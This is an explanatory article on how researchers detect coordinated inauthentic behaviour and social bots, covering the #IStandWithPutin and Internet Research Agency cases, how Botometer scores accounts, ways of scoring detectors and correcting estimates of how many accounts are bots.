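# Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on social media: how researchers tell bots, organised campaigns and spontaneous crowds apart

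## How influence campaigns work and what researchers can see of them

An influence campaign on social media is an organised effort to change what an audience believes, talks about or does. Many campaigns are open about who runs them, as when a charity asks its supporters to share a petition. Others conceal their organisers, who run accounts under invented names or write software that posts for them, so that a small operation looks like a large, spontaneous crowd. In 2018 Facebook named this practice coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and research grew quickly from then on. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies. The difficulty in most of this research is working out, usually from the posts alone, whether thousands of accounts pushing the same message are automated, organised or spontaneous.

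### A hashtag in March 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. *message based community detection on twitter*, by CASM Technology, a company that studies online harms, cites a finding that the hashtag #IStandWithPutin was "virtually nonexistent" on Twitter (now X) before 1 March. The news site Coda Story reported that accounts that had been tweeting about fuel shortages in Nigeria or Tamil nationalism in Sri Lanka then all switched to pro-Putin hashtags, memes and pictures on the same morning. Within days the hashtag had appeared in several countries on Twitter's trending lists, which show the topics it presents as currently popular.

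Someone who saw the hashtag there could explain it in four ways. Software might have posted it, or hired people posing as ordinary citizens might have. A pro-Russian movement might have openly asked its followers to use it. Or thousands of strangers might have agreed with the sentiment and each chosen the same obvious words.

CASM tracked 9,907 profiles that promoted support for Russia on 2 and 3 March. The BBC's *Ukraine war* reports that some of the activity came from real people in countries where Putin has genuine support, but many other profiles looked inauthentic because they were very new, retweeted in bulk and wrote little of their own. *IStandWithPutin hashtag trends amid dubious amplification efforts* (2022), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also reports that many of the amplifying accounts were created on the day of the invasion.

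A burst of new accounts is weaker evidence of a campaign than it may seem. Researchers at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (2022) counted about a million new accounts that posted about Ukraine between 1 February and 14 April, with a steep spike in the first days of the war. Their preliminary analysis found no sign of large-scale Russian propaganda from these accounts. Wars bring people onto Twitter, so an account opened on 24 February may belong to a propagandist or to someone who wanted the news.

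### Why anyone fakes popularity

Platforms rank posts partly by how people have responded to them, so likes, reposts and replies push a post into more feeds. A burst of posts with the same phrase pushes the phrase onto the trending list. A thousand purchased reposts therefore suggest to a reader that many people agree, and also carry the message to users who follow none of the accounts involved. Some of those users repost it themselves, and their genuine reposts push it into still more feeds. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as an illusion of widespread agreement that draws real users in. They add that campaigns also try to co-opt influential users with large audiences.

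Trending lists are easy to manipulate because a phrase needs only a short burst of activity to get onto them. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found more than 19,000 fake trends on Twitter, pushed by over 108,000 accounts. The attackers had taken over some of these accounts from real people. The researchers estimated that such attacks produced at least 20% of the top ten global trends. The attackers removed the activity as part of the attack, so a user who looked up the trend afterwards would find little of what had caused it.

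A campaign can also have effects beyond the platform, even if specialists detect it, when journalists treat the trending list as evidence of genuine popularity. Researchers recognised the manipulation behind the pro-Russian hashtags within days, and Twitter banned more than 100 accounts (Campbell, 2022, *Twitter is being manipulated with pro-Russia messaging*). By then, as Miller and Reffin point out in *#IstandwithRussia*, #IStandWithRussia had already appeared in *The Times* because it was trending.

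### Kinds of account and four questions

Researchers sort accounts first by who or what operates them. A bot, or social bot, is an account that software controls wholly or partly, though some reserve the word for full automation. A hybrid account, or cyborg, combines human and automated control. For example, a person may write the posts while a program schedules them and reposts allies. A sockpuppet is an account run by a person posing as someone else. Researchers often call paid sockpuppet operators "trolls", a word that elsewhere means anyone who provokes people online for fun. An ordinary user posts by hand as themselves, under a real name or a steady pseudonym. A hijacked account can change category overnight, but its earlier history is that of a real person.

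Researchers need to know more than what kind of account they are looking at. A bot that posts earthquake alerts deceives nobody, while a person can run a deceptive sockpuppet account by hand. It therefore helps to ask four separate questions. Is the account automated? Does it act together with others? Does it deceive people about who is speaking, who organised the activity or how many people take part? Who organised the activity?

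Studies of #IStandWithPutin addressed these questions separately. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022) tested for automation by running a random 26.5% of the accounts with at least one English tweet through Botometer, a tool that rates how closely an account resembles a bot. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology looked for coordination. In 230,000 tweets, Graham found several clusters of accounts that promoted the same #IStandWithPutin tweet close together in time, only some of which behaved like bots. The BBC examined deception, reporting on profiles that used stolen photographs of other people. Nobody outside Twitter could answer the fourth question, who was behind the accounts. The Australian news site Crikey, reporting Graham's results, concluded that this was impossible to tell without further evidence.

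### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company financed by the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin, ran the best-documented campaign of the 2010s. It targeted American audiences from 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice described its methods in a February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Prosecutors alleged that the company employed hundreds of people, with departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation, and that by July 2016 more than eighty of them worked on the section for the United States. Employees called "specialists" created accounts that seemed to belong to Americans. One of these, @TEN_GOP, posed as the account of a state political party and gathered more than 100,000 followers.

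Specialists worked day and night shifts so that their posts matched American time zones, and they received lists of U.S. holidays. Supervisors checked that posts looked as if Americans had written them and sent back corrections. A main account published material, and auxiliary accounts promoted it through links and reposts.

The U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* draws on press reports and leaked documents to describe the agency's daily routine. A former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, described a quota for each shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Documents leaked in 2014 set each worker a target of ten Twitter accounts and fifty tweets a day. If workers spread the tweets evenly, each account tweeted about five times a day, which is an unremarkable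 rate. The agency also fined staff who copied old posts instead of writing new ones.

Tests for automated accounts look for ones that post around the clock, post more than a person could or repeat the same text. The agency's working rules happened to remove all three signs, and its accounts would have passed as human because people ran them. A test for coordination is more likely to detect them, because an employee who comments 150 times a shift on colleagues' posts creates a dense web of links between accounts that pose as strangers.

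Russian activity on Twitter in 2016 also included automated accounts. Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019) gives separate totals for the 3,613 accounts it tied to the Internet Research Agency and for 50,258 automated accounts with some link to Russia that tweeted about the election. The automated accounts sent 2.12 million election tweets, about 1% of all election tweets on Twitter in that period. The size of "the Russian operation" therefore depends on which accounts are counted.

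### What platforms see and what outsiders see

A platform holds records that other users can't see, including the internet address and device behind each log-in, the phone number and email address on each account, and the payment details of anyone who buys an advertisement. In August 2018, another company warned Twitter about suspicious accounts from Iran. Twitter started from shared phone numbers and email addresses, then found accounts with Iranian mobile carriers and Iranian email addresses. Some of these accounts posed as Americans or news outlets.

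Organisers know what data platforms record and try to make it misleading. According to the indictment, the Internet Research Agency connected through rented servers in the United States to make its log-ins appear American. It also registered hundreds of email accounts with U.S. providers under false names and opened PayPal accounts with the stolen identities of real Americans. Twitter concedes that such disguises make it hard to attribute activity to an outside actor, and that it relies on governments and law enforcement for help. A platform can also see only the activity on its own service, which is why the tip about Iran had to come from elsewhere.

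Researchers outside the platforms work with public data: the text and time of posts, who reposted or replied to whom, links, hashtags, profile descriptions, follower counts and account creation dates. Twitter's data also named the application that sent each tweet, which can reveal the use of a scheduling tool. Researchers infer coordination when accounts behave more alike than they would expect of independent users. They can rarely establish more than that without a platform's help. Even the Senate committee depended largely on the companies to identify Russian accounts, and it concluded that no one, including the companies, knew the full scope of the activity.

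### Twitter's archives and the control accounts

In October 2018 Twitter published the 3,613 accounts it tied to the agency and 770 that it traced, less firmly, to Iran, along with more than 10 million tweets and 2 million images and videos. Outside researchers could check their methods against this data. By the time of *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), later releases had brought the archive to more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, with every tweet each account had sent since its creation. The public version hid the usernames of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, though some researchers obtained the originals, including for *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021). The labels are Twitter's own judgement, and the company has had to correct some of them. It first linked 228 of the accounts to Russia and later reassigned them to Venezuela.

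To learn whether some behaviour gives a campaign away, a researcher has to know how often ordinary people do the same thing, which an archive of removed accounts doesn't show. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) provides this comparison for 26 campaigns that the platform had attributed to 16 state actors. The team gathered every hashtag that a campaign's accounts had used, then searched for other accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. If a campaign account posted with #election on 10 September 2019, anyone else who did so that day could become a control account. The team collected up to 100 of each control account's posts from that day, for a total of more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts.

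Pantè and colleagues used these data to recheck a claim by Wang and colleagues that thirteen states were coordinating their campaigns with one another. Across 197 comparisons, no pair of countries differed significantly from the control accounts, which belonged to ordinary users. Some pairs did look close in the raw totals, and accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati operations interacted noticeably with those from Qatar, but the control accounts showed similar patterns. The p-values for these interactions were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The interactions were what one would expect of people talking about the same subjects.

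The control accounts only roughly match the campaign accounts. Seckin and colleagues report that in the median campaign, control accounts had used only 31% of the campaign's hashtags and covered 44% of the days on which it posted. A campaign that avoided hashtags has no proper control group. A larger problem is that the data include the removed accounts' full posting histories but only single days of posts from the controls. In the Cuban set, 503 campaign accounts have 4.8 million posts, about 9,500 each, while 30,099 control accounts have 1.35 million, about 45 each. A program that only counted posts would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but only because of how the researchers collected the data. Seckin and colleagues advise users of the data to pick accounts whose active periods match.

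### How to score a detector

Researchers can count a detector's mistakes when they have labelled accounts. Suppose 100 accounts discuss an election, 10 of them belong to a campaign, and a detector flags 12.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary accounts | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The four ordinary accounts in the first column are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of campaign accounts that the detector flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that flagged no accounts would still be 90% accurate.

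Most detectors give each account a score and flag those above a threshold the researcher chooses. Precision and recall both depend on that threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually reduces precision. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 10 campaign accounts and 90 ordinary ones, there are 900 such pairs. The table shows that 688 pairs (8 × 86) are in the right order and 8 (2 × 4) are in the wrong order. The order of the other 204 depends on the scores within each column, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99. A paper that reports only one of these measures therefore leaves out useful information about the detector's performance.

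Precision also depends on the share of ordinary accounts in the sample. If the same 10 campaign accounts are among 990 ordinary users instead of 90, and the detector errs at the same rate, it flags 44 ordinary accounts along with its 8 correct ones. Precision falls to 15%, while recall and the expected AUC stay the same. A detector that did well on a balanced test set can therefore produce far more false flags than correct ones when run on a whole platform.

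Detectors can mistake real people for bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) tested Botometer on accounts that people undoubtedly operate, and the tool misclassified 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. An apparent false positive can also come from an error in the labels. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a campaign that used #crypto, a hashtag popular with spammers. A ring of accounts pushing a cryptocurrency scam could then be included among the controls, and a detector that correctly caught the ring would get a lower precision score.

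## Automation: what counts as a bot and how a detector scores an account

Before testing whether an account is a bot, researchers must decide how much automation qualifies, and they disagree. Some count only fully automated accounts, while *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also counts partly automated ones. Gorwa and Guilbeault note in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) that many definitions also require the account to imitate a human user. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* uses "social bot" only for automated accounts that malicious operators pass off as people to manipulate opinion.

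Four ordinary accounts show how much depends on the choice.

| Account | Bot if full automation is required? | Bot if partial automation is enough? | Bot if it must also pose as a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news agency's feed, which posts every headline unattended | Yes | Yes | No |
| A politician's Twitter account, to which an app copies each Facebook post | Arguable | Yes | No |
| A person who writes posts and queues them in a scheduling tool | No | Yes, if read strictly | No |
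| A person who reposts 500 times a day by hand | No | No | No |

Researchers disagree about whether automated news feeds count as bots. In January 2021 Botometer rated the verified account of the news agency Reuters as a bot, and *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* counts this as an error. Cresci and colleagues reply that testers should judge a detector by its makers' definition of a bot, and they criticise the study for treating automatic headline feeds and accounts that cross-post through an app as human. For these accounts the disagreement is mostly about how to define a bot. But most of the flagged accounts the study examined showed no trace of automation, and those are errors under any definition.

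The politician's case is arguable because a person writes every word but software does all the posting. The scheduling tool is a matter of degree. A strict reading of the broad definition would count many press offices' accounts as bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether someone who queues tweets in Tweetdeck, a widely used program, is already a cyborg, and note that nobody has settled how much automation that takes.

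A person can repost 500 times a day without any software by reposting about once every two minutes for sixteen hours, yet a rule that flags high-volume accounts would flag that person. If the same person lets an app do the reposting, the account becomes partly automated, and its public posts may look no different. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that during the 2017 British general election some users volunteered their own profiles for this kind of political automation.

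### How Botometer scored an account

Definitions of a bot concern how an account is run, but outside researchers see only its public data, so most detectors learn from examples. Indiana University released Botometer, the tool that researchers used most on Twitter, in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It had served over a million requests by early 2016, according to *BotOrNot* (2016) by Davis, Varol and colleagues.

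The developers began with accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) lists 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans in the training data for the version they launched in 2018. About 22,000 of the bots came from a "honeypot" study, whose researchers ran accounts that posted meaningless messages and assumed that only bots would follow them. Almost as many advertised pornography. The team bought another 1,088 as fake followers, and people labelled some of the rest by hand. One collection consisted specifically of automated political accounts and contributed 62 bots.

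These examples matter more than any written definition. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, point out that a detector of this kind has no explicit definition of a bot, only the one implied by its training data. Botometer's makers described bots as accounts that software controls "completely or in part", but the honeypot study called its accounts "content polluters" and did not claim they were automated, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*.

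The program then turned each account into a list of numbers, which researchers call features. The 2018 version computed 1,209. They covered the profile, the account's friends, the network of retweets and mentions around it, and the timing, language and emotional tone of its posts. Some features compared one fact with another. A profile set to the time zone of the eastern United States looked suspicious if most of its followers were on Moscow time. An account also looked suspicious if its records showed an average of one tweet a day over five years but 500 a day over the last two days, since this pattern suggests the owner regularly deletes posts.

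The detector scored accounts with a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an account's features, such as whether it follows far more people than follow it, and then classes the account as "bot" or "human". The trees differ because the software builds each one from a random part of the training data. The raw score was the share of trees that classed the account as a bot, so 30 trees out of 100 gave a score of 0.30.

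This score only ranked accounts, so one at 0.30 was less bot-like than one at 0.40. Users often misread it. Some thought 0.30 meant a 30% chance that the account was a bot, and others thought it meant the account was 30% automated. In the 2018 version, the team used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities to yes/no outcomes, to convert the raw scores into values that matched the share of bots among training accounts with similar scores. The conversion kept accounts in the same order, so the AUC did not change. The website displayed the result on a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage people from reading it as a percentage.

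### The Bayes step

The converted score still assumed that about half of all accounts were bots, because Yang and colleagues had trained the model on roughly balanced data. Bots are rarer than that among ordinary accounts, so a given score is weaker evidence than it appears. The 2018 version therefore added a "complete automation probability", which uses Bayes' rule to combine the score with an assumption about how common bots are:

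P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / [P(bot) × P(S | bot) + P(human) × P(S | human)]

P(bot | S) is the probability that an account with score S is a bot. P(bot) is the prior, the share of bots one expects before looking at the score, and Botometer used 0.15. P(S | bot) and P(S | human) describe how often bots and humans receive that score. The team estimated them by fitting smooth curves to the scores of the labelled accounts.

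Suppose 16% of bots and 2% of humans get scores in a certain narrow band. Among 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, 24 bots and 17 humans fall in the band, so an account there has a 59% chance of being a bot (24 out of 41). The same score would mean an 89% chance if half the accounts were bots, and a 30% chance if only 5% were. When 15% of accounts are bots, a score has to be almost six times as common among bots as among humans before an account with that score is more likely than not to be a bot.

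The 15% figure is the top of a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* objects that an earlier version of Botometer produced this estimate, with no manual check of the results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the prior should vary and should be higher for a sample of accounts chosen because they look suspicious. The measure's name is also misleading, because the training labels did not separate fully automated accounts from partly automated ones, so the number could not show that automation was complete.

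### Why a good score on old bots was not enough

In cross-validation, where a model trains on part of the labelled data and is tested on the rest, the 2018 version reached an AUC of 0.97. It was generally less accurate on collections it had not trained on. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues show one reason in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023). In one widely used collection, a single yes/no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The collection's human accounts had all tweeted the word "earthquake", because they came from research on natural disasters. As with the control accounts for Twitter's archives, a detector could score well just by recognising how researchers had gathered the data.

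Cresci and colleagues think it is unfair to compare a rule fitted to one collection with a tool meant for all of Twitter, but they agree that detectors trained on labelled accounts transfer badly to new kinds of bot. Botometer's fourth version tried to reduce the problem by training a separate forest for each class of bot, as Yang, Varol and colleagues explain in *Social Bots* (2023). For example, fake followers stood out by how many accounts they followed relative to their own followers, and bots that promoted or attacked politicians by the emotional tone of their tweets. Another forest recognised humans, and the account's final score came from whichever forest gave the clearest result.

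### From single accounts to groups

Bot operators were adapting at the same time. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three generations of bots. Until about 2011, bots had sparse profiles, few social connections and clear signs of automation. The second generation had detailed profiles and often followed one another to seem popular. From about 2016, bots appeared with stolen names and photographs, many real followers and a few malicious posts scattered among many neutral ones. A classifier that worked well on bots from 2011 to 2013 failed on this generation. Platforms had removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer ones.

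Newer bots resemble real users more than they resemble older bots, and many are hybrids whose owners sometimes operate them by hand. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite a finding that any human involvement is enough to mislead a detector that examines one account at a time. But an operator who wants to fake a crowd needs many accounts working towards the same end, and their common control leaves traces that no single account shows. Several teams began looking for those traces in 2012–13. Cresci classified 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that in 2018, for the first time, new detectors that examined groups outnumbered those that examined single accounts.

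One such method writes each account's history as a string of letters, say P for a post, S for a share and R for a reply. It then finds the longest sequence that a set of accounts have in common and flags the set if that sequence is suspiciously long. If people chose among the three actions at random with equal probability, two independent accounts would match on a given run of twenty actions about once in 3.5 billion tries. But real people have habits, and two users who only repost have identical strings, so the enthusiast who reposts 500 times a day is a hard case here too. Other methods compare the times at which accounts post, because software that runs many accounts tends to make them act together.

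Group methods often need no labelled examples, so they avoid the problem of outdated training data. They take more computation because they may have to compare every account with every other, and a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Cresci also notes that they can miss a small, loosely coordinated set of bots, which may leave too little evidence, and can mistake a tightly coordinated group of people for bots.

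That last error arises because group methods detect coordination, which people can achieve without software. Measuring coordination, for example with similarity networks that link accounts whose behaviour overlaps, became a separate field. Detectors that look for different signs can give almost unrelated results. *Insights into elections* compared Botometer with two other tools on tweets about the 2018 U.S. midterm elections. One of them, DeBot, looks for accounts that tweet in synchrony. Together the tools flagged 254,492 accounts as bots, but all three flagged only eight of them.

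### Spotting bots by eye

People judging profiles have the same difficulty as detectors. Cresci reports an experiment in which hundreds of tech-savvy social media users tried to tell bots from genuine accounts. They recognised the older bots 91% of the time but the newer ones only 24% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Politics affects these judgements. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, showed Twitter profiles with partisan personas to 656 people. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, and Democrats to mistake conservative humans for bots. Conservative profiles were harder to judge overall, and Republicans did worse on the task. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, found that both Democrats and Republicans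 were more likely to attribute a tweet to a bot when it contradicted their views. The pattern held when the researchers used tweets from Russian government bots alongside comparable tweets by people.

However, Assenmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues that found this bias only among the more experienced Twitter users, not among participants in general. Wischnewski and colleagues suspected that these users were calling accounts bots to express disagreement, whether or not they believed it. If so, part of the measured bias comes from how people chose to answer rather than from misjudging the accounts.

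Assenmacher and colleagues collected 22 million English replies posted on Twitter from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot", and trained a language model on 2,000 hand-labelled examples to pick out accusations. It found more than 9 million. The accusations changed around 2017, and the researchers conclude that people now use the word mainly to deny that the other person is human. In a study of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook posts in 2019, Halperin likewise found commenters using "bot" to belittle right-wing users who were real people.

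People labelled many of the accounts that detectors learn from. Hays and colleagues note that human labellers tend to class accounts with opposing views as bots. A detector trained on such labels can reproduce this bias in a score that looks neutral. For the same reason, Assenmacher and colleagues warn against using accusations from other users as training labels.

### After Twitter closed its free data

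Botometer depended on Twitter's data service. To score an account, its fourth version fetched the account's 200 most recent tweets and recent mentions of it. After Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free access to the service, and academic access stopped in April 2023. Yang and colleagues report that many projects relying on Twitter data, including studies of spam and bots, shut down or paused. Their January 2024 chapter still directs readers to Botometer's website and to a programmatic version for people with a Twitter developer account.

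Researchers can also score accounts from older collections of tweets using BotometerLite, a simpler but less accurate model released alongside the fourth version of Botometer. It uses only profile information, and every tweet collected through Twitter's API included a copy of its author's profile at that moment, so the model needs no further data from Twitter.

Researchers still publish studies that use Botometer scores. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people talk about false news, used the tool to check whether very active accounts in its Twitter sample were bots. The researchers inspected all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. Because of this and the tool's known false positives, they kept all 272 in the sample. Their manual check was more informative than the score, and Cresci and colleagues recommend one for every study that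 uses a detector.

No single tool has taken Botometer's place in the recent literature. Rodič's *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reviewed 49 publications and found that Twitter still dominated them. Common methods included random forests, language models that classify an account's text, and graph neural networks, which learn from the connections between accounts. Some researchers have moved to other platforms, as in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, though Yang and colleagues were unsure how well this would work.

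In the July 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues call bot detection "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They note that many new detectors still train partly on obsolete data, and that the accounts in a collection usually predate its publication by a few years. The collections used for Botometer's last major version all date from 2020 or earlier, before language models that write fluent posts became cheap and widely available.

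## Prevalence: why estimates of the share of bots disagree

Prevalence is the true share of accounts in a population that are bots. Researchers outside the platform cannot observe it directly, so they usually collect the accounts that discussed some topic, run a detector such as Botometer on them, and report the share that scores above a threshold. Published shares for Twitter range from about 2% to nearly half. Some of that spread comes from real differences between groups of accounts, but a large part comes from differences in how researchers count.

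### Early estimates

Bessi and Ferrara (2016) made the best-known early count in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*. They collected 20.7 million tweets from 2.8 million accounts. Twitter's limits on data requests prevented them from scoring every account, so they ran Botometer on the 50,000 most active, and 7,183 scored above 0.5. From this they estimated that, across the whole conversation, 400,000 bots (15% of accounts) had sent 3.8 million tweets (19%).

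The 50,000 accounts in the sample were only 2% of the total, though they wrote about 60% of the tweets. The other 98% wrote about three tweets each, and Bessi and Ferrara assumed that bots were equally common among them. This is doubtful, because frequent posting is one of the signs that the detector associates with bots. The estimated share of tweets written by bots is more reliable than the estimated share of accounts that are bots, since the sample covered most of the tweets.

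*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 9–15% of active English-speaking Twitter accounts were bots, and Botometer's makers later used this estimate to set their 15% prior. The range comes from training the detector on different examples, rather than from a margin of error. Training on recently labelled accounts alone gave up to 15%, and mixing in older accounts from the honeypot study lowered the figure. The researchers added that even 15% could be too low, because sophisticated bots might have fooled the people who labelled the accounts. In 2014, Twitter had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that 5% to 8.5% of its users were bots.

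*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) reviewed the published studies and found a range of 9–21%, with an average of about 12.5%. The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ferrara worked on several of them, including the 2017 estimate. The summary figure also covers accounts that spam by Twitter's definition, and people can also spam by hand.

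Estimates of the share of bots depend on which accounts are counted as much as on how a bot is defined. When Elon Musk tried to withdraw from buying Twitter in 2022, the company said that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, those it could show advertisements to, were automated. Musk said the number was far higher, as Walsh recounts in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*. An outsider's estimate of the share of bots among accounts that tweet about an election could not settle that dispute, because many of Twitter's daily users never tweet about politics, or at all.

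### The "nearly half" claim of May 2020

On 20 May 2020 the American broadcaster NPR reported that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about the coronavirus were likely bots (Michigan Public, 2020). The figure came from a Carnegie Mellon University team led by Kathleen Carley, which had collected more than 200 million tweets since January but had not yet published a study.

Journalists reported the finding in incompatible ways. NPR's headline was about accounts, but its text attributed 45% of the tweets to bots. MIT Technology Review's *Nearly half of Twitter accounts pushing to reopen America may be bots* (2020) gave a figure of 45–60% of accounts, and added that Carley's team normally found 10–20% around elections and disasters. Bloomberg (2020) found about a dozen outlets reporting that bots produced more than half of all coronavirus content on Twitter, a claim it judged "not quite true".

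Carley gave the most precise version of the estimate in a seminar on 31 March, quoted in the blog post *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020). About 45% of users were "more than 50% likely to be bots", meaning that the team's own detector, Bot-Hunter, had given them a bot probability above 50%.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots* reported more figures without explaining how the team obtained them. It classed 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters as bots. In the debate about lifting lockdowns, it attributed 34% of the tweets to accounts that were definitely bots and 66% to accounts that were possibly people with bot assistance. Since these shares add up to 100%, leaving no tweets for people posting unaided, they are presumably shares of the suspicious tweets alone.

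Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher who also builds bots, looked for a paper, data or code behind the claim and found none. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, said the company had seen no evidence for it. In an article published by the NZ Herald, Carley said that another group had once taken the team's data and published first. Carley had shared early results because journalists and colleagues were asking about them, and hoped to provide a service.

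Other counts from 2020 were much lower. *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset* (2020) also used Bot-Hunter but counted only accounts scoring at least 0.75, and flagged 14% of 3,629 users. *Extracting a Knowledge Base of COVID-19 Events from Social Media* (2020) used Botometer's "complete automation probability" with a cut-off of 0.6 and flagged 2.4% of 7,326 users. The three groups of users differed, so the thresholds cannot explain the whole gap between 45% and 2.4%.

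### Accounts, tweets, interactions and readers

The estimated share of bots can differ considerably depending on whether researchers count accounts or tweets, and counting interactions changes it further. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) examines the core of the Twitter network around the George Floyd protests of 2020, and estimates that about 88% of interactions at the peak had a bot on at least one side. That figure is higher than the share of bots among the participants because it includes exchanges between a bot and a person. If accounts interacted at random, bots would need to take only 65% of the places in these exchanges to produce the same 88%.

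Counting interactions also magnifies the detector's mistakes, because wrongly flagging either participant makes the whole interaction appear to involve a bot. In a network with no bots, a detector that wrongly flagged a random tenth of accounts would make about 19% of interactions appear to involve one.

None of these measures shows how many people saw the material. During the argument over the Carnegie Mellon figure, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan objected that bots can post endlessly without anyone reading them, so researchers should measure exposure. Sarah Jackson, who studied dozens of networks around #BlackLivesMatter with two colleagues, said that spam bots were almost always on the edges of these networks and interacted with very few real people.

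### Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test

To estimate how wrong a bot count is likely to be, researchers need accounts they already know to be bots or humans. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, gathered 4,134 accounts. These included 1,018 politicians in Germany and the United States, and 955 bots, most of which openly described themselves as bots. The other 2,161 were accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled as bots or humans and used to train the tool. From March to June 2019, a script requested a Botometer score for every account each day.

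These were easy cases, and some were in the training data, so Botometer should have done well. Its overall AUC was 0.85, but the result depended heavily on the population. The AUC was 0.93 for American politicians and the self-declared bots, but 0.76 for German politicians and German-language bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then worked out what a typical study would find. They sampled 100,000 accounts from their data, with replacement, so that 15% were bots. They flagged every account that scored above 0.76, a strict threshold taken from an earlier study of the followers of German political parties. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2. With the German politicians and the mostly English-language bots, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to 0.1.

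The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A researcher who ran the same accounts through the tool a month later could therefore count a different number of bots, even if nobody had changed how they ran their accounts.

### How a detector finds bots where there are none

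With 15,000 bots among 100,000 accounts, a detector with a recall of 0.2 flags 3,000 of the bots. At a precision of 0.59, those 3,000 are 59% of all flagged accounts, so the detector flags about 5,100 accounts in total, and about 2,100 of them belong to people. The false positive rate, the share of people wrongly flagged, is therefore about 2,100 out of 85,000, or about 2.45%.

The following table keeps these two error rates (20% of bots flagged, 2.45% of people flagged) and changes only the number of bots.

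| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of all accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (15%) | 3,000 | 2,100 | 5.1% | 59% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 400 | 2,400 | 2.8% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 2,450 | 2.5% | 0% |

A study that reported the flagged share as the share of bots would give 5.1% in the first row, about a third of the true figure, and too high a figure in the second. In the last row it would report 2,450 bots in a population that has none, and any politics or posting habits it attributed to them would be those of people. The flagged share is almost the same whether 2% of accounts are bots or none are, so it can hardly distinguish a small bot problem from no problem. It is right only when bots make up about 3% of accounts, because the missed bots and the wrongly flagged people then cancel out.

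### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. The flagged accounts consist of the bots that the detector catches and the people that it wrongly flags:

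flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the first row of the table, this gives (5.08% − 2.45%) / (20% − 2.45%) = 15%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula has no solution if recall equals the false positive rate, because the test then flags people and bots at the same rate.

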